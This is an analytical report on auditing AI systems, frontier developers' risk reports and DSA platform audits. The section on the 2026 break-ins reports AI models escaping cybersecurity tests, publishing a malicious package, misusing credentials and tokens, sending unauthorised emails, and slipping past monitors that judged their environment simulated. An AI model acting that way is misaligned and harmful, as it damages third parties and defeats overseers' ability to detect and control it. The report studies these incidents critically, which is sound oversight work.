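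A system may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. The supplier could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a better model, or a capable model might itself recognise the test. Gomez and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception, had limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when it evaluated them. That reasoning could have contained clues that the models' answers did not.

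A simpler precaution for the CV tool is for the auditor to take last month's real applications from the employers' own records, run them through the test version and compare the new scores with the ones the employers received. A large difference would mean the auditor was testing the wrong system.

### How much should the auditor see?

The case for deeper access is that a company can have good paperwork and poor controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed known weaknesses, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies would have missed this. If an auditor can only send CVs to a tool and read the scores, they may find a bias but not its cause.

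Developers have serious reasons to refuse auditors access. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are valuable enough to steal, and every outsider with a copy gives thieves another chance to get them. Training methods are trade secrets. Providing access also takes money and staff time. In an illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues, an audit of how a company tests its models for dangerous hacking skills takes 100 days of work. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so the findings could soon be out of date even if a large team finished in a month.

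They suggest several ways to limit the danger. General auditors would see policies and governance records, while only technical specialists would see the weights. The specialists would work in a "clean room" on computers with no clipboard, screen capture or way to export data. For the most sensitive material, they would have to visit the developer's headquarters. The developer could also limit how long they had access and how many questions they could ask the model.

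These measures address theft better than they address cost, and the developer still controls the room. They are also more than the CV tool needs, because its auditor can test the claim about reviewers without seeing any weights. The auditor does need logs and rejected CVs, so the stronger objection to access is the applicants' privacy.

### An early trial of outside assurance

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built a method for outsiders to assess a whole AI project, from the first idea to monitoring after release. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe its four parts:

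- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each role, including users and affected people
- a grid for rating each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and its outcomes
- a template for the final report.

The lowest of the four overall grades is for companies that give the assessor inadequate access. This is a good feature because it visibly penalizes companies for withholding evidence.

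The team tried the method on two systems. One labelled documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Two of the researchers applied the method, and the team interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems. It also gave six experts in AI auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

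The interviews showed that managers at the private firm had pushed for the labelling tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool would work. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people and couldn't find out. On both projects, some of the staff who had made the early decisions had left, which is a reason to start an assessment early.

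Most of the experts thought the method was comprehensive and usable. One said that mistakes in applying it could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

The trial is weak evidence that the method can test a file. Under the method, assessors should collect data, code and models, but the researchers collected none of these for the two systems, so the trial relied on inquiry. Their access was arguably inadequate on their own scale. They had also used the first system to design the rating grid, so only the housing tool tested the grid on a new system. PwC, which sells assurance, was one of the sponsors.

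Two of the experts wanted an ongoing partnership between the assessor and the company. This would help the company improve, but after a few rounds the assessor would be judging the results of its own advice.

### A test for each document

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers of the most capable models set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team would examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's decision-making. Tests of the model give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can fail to reflect what the technology does.

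The most useful part of the proposal is a list of 13 kinds of evidence, each with an example of how to test it. Some of the tests would suit a small supplier too:

| Evidence | Test in the proposal | Version for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find cases where it stopped or changed a release | Find a version that the supplier held back because it exceeded the limit of 100 |
| Board and committee minutes | Check whether releases went ahead despite unresolved concerns | Ask how the chief executive answered the head of testing's dissent |
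| Saved copies of the model | Check that the tested version is the one in use | Compare the hashes |
| Full reports of simulated attacks | Check that fixes deal with causes and not just particular prompts | Reword the career gap and see whether the low score returns |
| Incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes | Follow one complaint through to a new test |

An auditor can test a document by looking for something that happened because of it. A company can write a safety framework in a week, but it can't easily produce a genuine example of the framework delaying a profitable release. Having no such example doesn't prove the framework is useless, since every release may have been safe, but the auditor should ask how close any release came to being delayed.

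Gomez and colleagues illustrate their audit design with invented examples and report no results from a company that has tried it. An internal team knows the company well and can see secret material without sending it outside, but outsiders may doubt that the company is judging itself fairly. The researchers therefore favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

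### Shared blind spots and "applied" controls

Auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the CV tool and the auditor's software both run on the same language model, both may mark down career gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore add two more grades to their grade for who controls and pays the auditor. These cover the technology that the auditor shares with the system and the records behind the audit:

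| Grade | Shared technology | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | No AI component in common, and fixed rules for the most important checks | Records from protected hardware, which the provider can't secretly invent |

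The audit gets the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appointed the auditor but the auditor used the company's own model and relied on the system's own account, the audit would get 0.

Some simple mathematics shows why shared technology matters. Suppose that the tool and the AI auditor each miss a fraction *p* of errors, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss an error is

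p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the file's writer and its auditor each miss 10% of errors. Both will miss 1% of errors if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), and 10% if they always miss the same ones (ρ = 1), in which case the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, both would miss about 5% of errors. The panel was rating text, not auditing, so the correlation may not carry over.

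Without such grades, a risk score can fall even though no independent check has shown that the risk is lower. For example, the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit lists testing by outside experts as a treatment. Suppose a department accurately marks this treatment as "applied" and lowers the likelihood of a risk from 4 to 2. With an impact of 4, the score falls from 16 to 8. But if the experts used the same model family as the system, and the system's operator can rewrite the logs, Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade that check 0. They suggest writing the three grades beside each treatment. This would take little effort, though a department that graded its own checks might be too generous.

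Their estimates of how many faults each kind of audit would find are less useful. In their model, an internal team that relies on a second AI agent of the same family and on the provider's logs reports 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in two others. The 5.9% comes from values they chose, and other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also doesn't count faults that the human auditors find themselves.

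One of the chosen values is that an outside firm, paid by the company it audits, reports 90% of the faults it finds. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests 90% could be far too high.

### Who pays the auditor?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid themselves. As safeguards, the state barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

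In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in and around two cities to new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

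The engineers also checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The paper's estimates for all pollutants work out as follows:

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |

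The new rules cut false reports by about 81%. Under the old rules, auditors reported only about a third of the readings that were over the limit, compared with 86% under the new ones. These shares don't correspond exactly to Ghanem and Al-Bander's 90%, because an auditor who took no measurement had found no fault to report, but the buyer of an audit is harmed whether the auditor leaves out a fault or doesn't take the measurement.

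The auditors also chose their false readings carefully. For dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old rules fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. This is good evidence that the auditors knew how to do the job and that the incentives explained the difference in their reports.

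Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so the reform didn't clearly bring more plants into compliance.

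The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every part applied to every plant under the new rules. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Gujarat made random assignment permanent in 2015, with plants paying a fixed cost, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Duflo and colleagues think that auditors face poor incentives in every market where the audited company hires them, but they warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways. Engineers can check a chimney reading by repeating it with the same instrument, but an audit of a hiring system may depend on who counts as qualified, and recruiters may disagree about that. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to assign at random, while few people can evaluate the most capable AI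 models, and developers would object to giving a randomly chosen firm access to their secrets. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. A truthful audit might change much less in a country where the AI regulator has never fined anyone.

The re-checks would be the easiest part to copy for a CV tool. A regulator could keep its own secret set of test CVs and run them through a fifth of the audited tools a few weeks after each audit. This would catch an auditor who had invented the model's error rate. The regulator would also have to plant CVs at employers to catch an auditor who had invented the human reviewers' error rate.

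## What do the developers of the most capable models report?

A CV-screening tool does one task, so its supplier can count the applicants it wrongly rejects. People ask a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT to write software, summarise contracts, plan laboratory work and do many other tasks. Its developer therefore can't list every hazard, and no set of 1,500 test cases would represent what users do with it.

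Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models report mainly on a few extreme harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. AI has not yet caused such a catastrophe, so risk estimates can't be checked against an accident rate. Developers also run most of the tests themselves.

A system card describes one new model, its test results and its safeguards (the companies' usual word for controls). A risk report covers a developer's models together. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and limited it to a few catastrophic risks. An employer could not use it to find out whether Claude marks down job applicants for career gaps.

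### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these duties: providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code that independent experts drafted, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires:

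- a framework, written in advance, that explains how the developer will assess systemic risks and respond to them
- a report on each model, which the AI Office should normally receive before the model goes on the market
- a reasoned decision that the systemic risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something
- incident reports, which the law firm BCLP says are due within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

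The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as the CV tool's supplier did with its limit of 100 people. A developer's risk levels mostly describe what a model can do, so it is easier to dispute whether a model has reached one than whether a count of people has reached the supplier's limit. The public sees less of this than the AI Office does, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

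Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories. All of these developers must obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU, whether or not they signed. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

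The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

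### Three American states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It will also require them to publish a framework, but they must report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation could cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

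Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own framework, but it would be harder to fault a developer that had followed its own loose framework.

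### One risk, from threat to release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. Their *System Card* (2026) covers the threat that someone uses the model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic divides this threat into two levels. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

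After testing, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic decided that the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model were enough for the new one.

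OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two similar levels, High and Critical. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It released the model with safeguards that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test, including automated monitoring of conversations. OpenAI's approach lets a company guard against a danger before proving it exists, but readers learn more about the model from Anthropic's finding. Each company set its own levels, judged its own results and decided to release its model.

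A company can also change its risk thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later rewrote the threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which describes the change, Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. Anthropic disclosed the change, and the new wording may describe the danger better, but the revision resembles relaxing a standard after seeing the test results.

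### Filters that were off for eleven months

The same Risk Report states that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have revealed the problem.

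Anthropic used another Claude model to search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The clean sample of 30 is only partly reassuring. By the rule of three, misuse could still be present in up to about 10% of the transcripts it was drawn from. Anthropic also wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors, and that attacker's transcripts would have been among those that staff mostly skipped.

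In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. It has now corrected that rating to low and thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Anthropic (2026) separately reports that it disrupted real attempts at misuse, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026, but such a report can include only attempts the company noticed.

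### What outsiders could check

Most of the published outside review comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February report had a section on the risk that AI would automate AI research and speed up progress dangerously, which cited a survey of how people used the model. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

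METR had far more access when it reviewed the August version, including a private copy of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer sets such a threshold to give itself time to prepare, so crossing it unnoticed would matter even while the risk was low.

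*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then edit the draft before METR approved the final text. Working unpaid removes one pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. But the developer still controls what reviewers see, and reviewers may want to be invited back.

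Neither of METR's reviews of the August report covers the biological safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not yet used that power.

### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's reports also rate the risk from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The ratings can be set beside what Anthropic later found in its own test records:

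| Date | Rating or event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report: "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| February 2026 | Report on Opus 4.6: "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Report on Mythos Preview: very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | System card for Mythos 5: "very low" |
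| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report: raised to "low" |
| 9 September 2026 | Anthropic discloses the January case and revises its explanation |

The first of these ratings comes from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. For the next rating, Anthropic had evidence that Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens (which give access to accounts), according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned how reliably the assessment behind it would have detected a misaligned model. In June, Anthropic corrected a summary's description of the risk from "low" to "very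 low".

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

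Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blamed operations more than the models, which it said had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original test with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and regretted relying on the model's stated beliefs. An auditor would make a similar mistake by accepting a manager's word that reviewers read every CV.

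A separate case further weakens the excuse of a configuration mistake. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other developers had similar problems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

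None of this strictly contradicts a "very low" rating, because Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophe and the break-ins were far smaller. That is a weakness of the rating, since almost nothing short of a disaster could prove it wrong. The reports identified the type of behaviour better than its severity. Anthropic says it had seen milder forms of both problems, but that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

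The January case is more awkward because the evidence was already in Anthropic's records when it wrote its February reports, and its first search in July missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. But when Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Claude's review could have missed other cases for the same reason.

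In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" without a new calculation. It wrote that it did so because it was less certain, and that its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to a review that Anthropic commissioned from Claude and published with the report, senior staff had argued on both sides. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) helps explain why the arguments can't settle the rating. Four claims, each that hidden and pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", support the conclusion that it is "very unlikely". This inference works if the claims are largely independent. But several could fail together if models can recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists as a limitation.

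The new laws might not have revealed the break-ins any sooner. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test, so the break-ins would probably not count. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes closer to covering them, but the five days start only when the developer knows what happened.

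### Candid reports by an interested party

The best argument for these reports is that they contain so much that embarrasses the companies publishing them. Few companies in any industry publish a correction to their last safety rating, or a reviewer's complaint like Claude's that a section is "more reassuring than the full record supports". In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

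Readers can't check that condition. Anthropic sells the models it assesses, chooses the thresholds and decides what to redact. In its review, Claude also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour. Claude is hardly independent of Anthropic, but for this review it had access to internal records that the public lacks.

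Comparing companies is also difficult, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have a cleaner record than one that did. Anthropic found its break-ins when it searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers have instead scored what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release. Readers would need information about what happened after release to compare a risk report with outcomes.

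In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 risk management criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from every other framework would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

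Both studies score what companies have written, so neither could detect a detailed but wrong statement. Anthropic's July account of the break-ins was long, specific and prompt, so it would probably have scored well.

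## What have the published risk reports and audits of large online platforms shown?

Readers can rarely compare a frontier developer's risk report with what its models later did, but they have a better chance of making such a comparison for large online platforms. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year and to reduce those risks. An independent auditor then examines their compliance, and the companies publish the risk reports, the audits and their replies to the auditors. The European Commission can also investigate a platform and collect its own evidence.

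Many of these risks come from AI. Recommender systems choose which videos or products each person sees, moderation systems find and remove forbidden posts, and chatbots such as Grok, on the social network X, produce text and images. Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, public health and children. Article 35 requires their measures against these risks to be reasonable, proportionate and effective.

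The AI Act's technical files will mostly stay private, so the DSA has probably produced the best record so far of what companies write when they have to publish their risk assessments.

### What the auditors checked

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in 2024. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure for Articles 34 and 35. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a measure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law.

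A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. TikTok launched its TikTok Lite Rewards programme without this assessment and later withdrew the programme from the EU. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment. They didn't say that any particular feature should have had one, because that would have meant deciding what counts as a critical impact.

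The auditors' approach largely left each platform to set the standard for its own audit. They had some reason to be cautious, since the duties were new and nobody had settled how to measure compliance.

### Better marks, same overall verdict

The results of the second round of audits, published in late 2025, appear better than those of the first. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 platforms and search engines with the 19 audited the year before. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits some platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

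Yet 19 of the 23 (83%) received a negative overall opinion, compared with 84% the year before. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

The two results are compatible because the smaller percentages count opinions on single duties, and an auditor examines dozens of duties at each platform. Suppose a platform has 60 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion. The chance that it receives no negative opinions is 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2%. In practice, negative opinions cluster at some platforms, so more of the others should receive none, but a platform with a few negative opinions usually also receives a negative overall verdict.

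According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any single duty, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason. (KPMG also calls Stripchat and Snapchat the only platforms without a negative opinion, which doesn't fit what it writes about X.) A negative overall opinion alone therefore doesn't show whether a platform had many serious failings, a few late notifications, or a pending investigation.

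The average for single duties is no better as a guide to safety, because easy duties count as much as hard ones. KPMG's figures for 2025 include these:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities a point of contact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
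| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors gave their clearest answers where the law is most specific. On the two duties that matter most for safety, fewer than a third of the opinions were fully positive, and auditors asked for better documentation in many of their comments. KPMG also found that platforms often did not link their risk mitigations to measurable controls.

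The fall in negative opinions may overstate the improvement too. The three shares for each year add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives eight positive and two negative opinions one year, and the next year's auditor gives the same eight positive opinions but reaches no conclusion on the other two duties. The negative share would fall from 20% to zero even if the platform had changed nothing.

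### What counted as proof

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, looked more closely at four of the first audit reports. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Two of the researchers independently read the reports, about 180 pages in all. The team then recorded how the auditors had tested three rules about algorithms, what evidence they cited, which limits they admitted and what they concluded. The auditors had used very different tests for the same rules:

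| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must be able to change how the recommender works | Compared its output before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No advertising to minors that relies on profiling them | Said the system sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users gave; Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so age checks went unexamined |
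| No advertising that targets people by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted options | Noted that a contract made another party responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

The auditors gave YouTube a positive conclusion on minors, but the published report doesn't include an accuracy figure or explain how they tested the system. A single accuracy figure might not have shown how well the system identified minors. Suppose a platform has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and correctly classifies 98% of the adults but only 60% of the minors. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but it treats 40,000 minors as adults.

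Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their tests tended to reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims received positive ones. If this pattern is general, it rewards auditors for not disclosing what they couldn't check. But the researchers read only the public versions of four reports from two firms, and the Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical. EY may have put its accuracy figures in a confidential annex available to the Commission but not the public.

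The researchers would also like auditors to use simulated users, which are programs that pose as users, behave in a set way and record what the platform shows. For the rule on minors, an auditor could create accounts for a 14-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same interests and compare their adverts. Such tests can uncover things that documents don't, including false explanations from the platform itself. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, certain accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

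The researchers work in this field themselves, so their favorable view of it is to be expected. They acknowledge that small choices, such as how long a simulated user stays online, can change the result. An auditor would have to publish those choices along with the findings.

### A residual risk of "Medium"

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy group in The Hague, reviewed three years of risk reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, concentrating on fundamental rights. According to its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, each report is over 100 pages long, and the later ones are easier to read but not meaningfully better in content.

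In its 2025 report, TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium". It listed the five rights it considered most relevant but didn't explain how it chose them, how severe or likely the harm to each was, or which was harmed most. The supplier of the CV tool estimated that between 70 and 126 people a year would wrongly lose an interview, and an auditor could check that estimate by repeating the supplier's tests. Nobody can check "Medium" this way, because almost any amount of harm could fit the word. X sorts its residual risks into three tiers but doesn't publish the thresholds between them, so nobody can check its ratings either.

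ECNL also found that Facebook and Instagram describe how harms "can manifest" without reporting how often those harms occurred. That might be acceptable in a first report, when a company has little experience with these assessments, but by its third report it should have two years of results.

The platforms have published some figures that their risk reports don't explain. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, or about 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate.

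TikTok's two figures don't necessarily conflict, although ECNL treats the reversals as evidence of a high error rate. People are more likely to appeal when the platform has made a mistake, so appealed decisions are a biased sample. If TikTok had removed 100 million items with 98% accuracy, 2 million removals would have been wrong, more than enough to explain 1.3 million reinstatements. ECNL is right, though, that TikTok should have discussed the reversals in its risk report, because 2 million mistaken removals would matter for free expression.

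X cited appeals as evidence that its labels restricting a post's reach were about 99% accurate. It reported that users appealed against about 2% of these labels and that 1% of those appeals succeeded. This calculation leaves out the roughly 98% of labels that nobody appealed against and every post that should have been labelled but wasn't. The same method would give YouTube's moderation an accuracy of only 49%, which would be just as misleading.

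### How X replaced a critical auditor

In the first round of audits, only X received negative opinions on its management of systemic risks. FTI Consulting, which was not one of the three dominant firms, issued them. Albert reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed the influence of its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but couldn't produce it.

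FTI also criticised X for counting its policy of leaving more borderline posts up, while showing them to fewer people, only as a control. FTI expected X to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too, since the posts stay online. The draft standard for the AI Act makes the same point about controls that create new risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's audit recommendations on its systemic-risk duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating these duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the next audit, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

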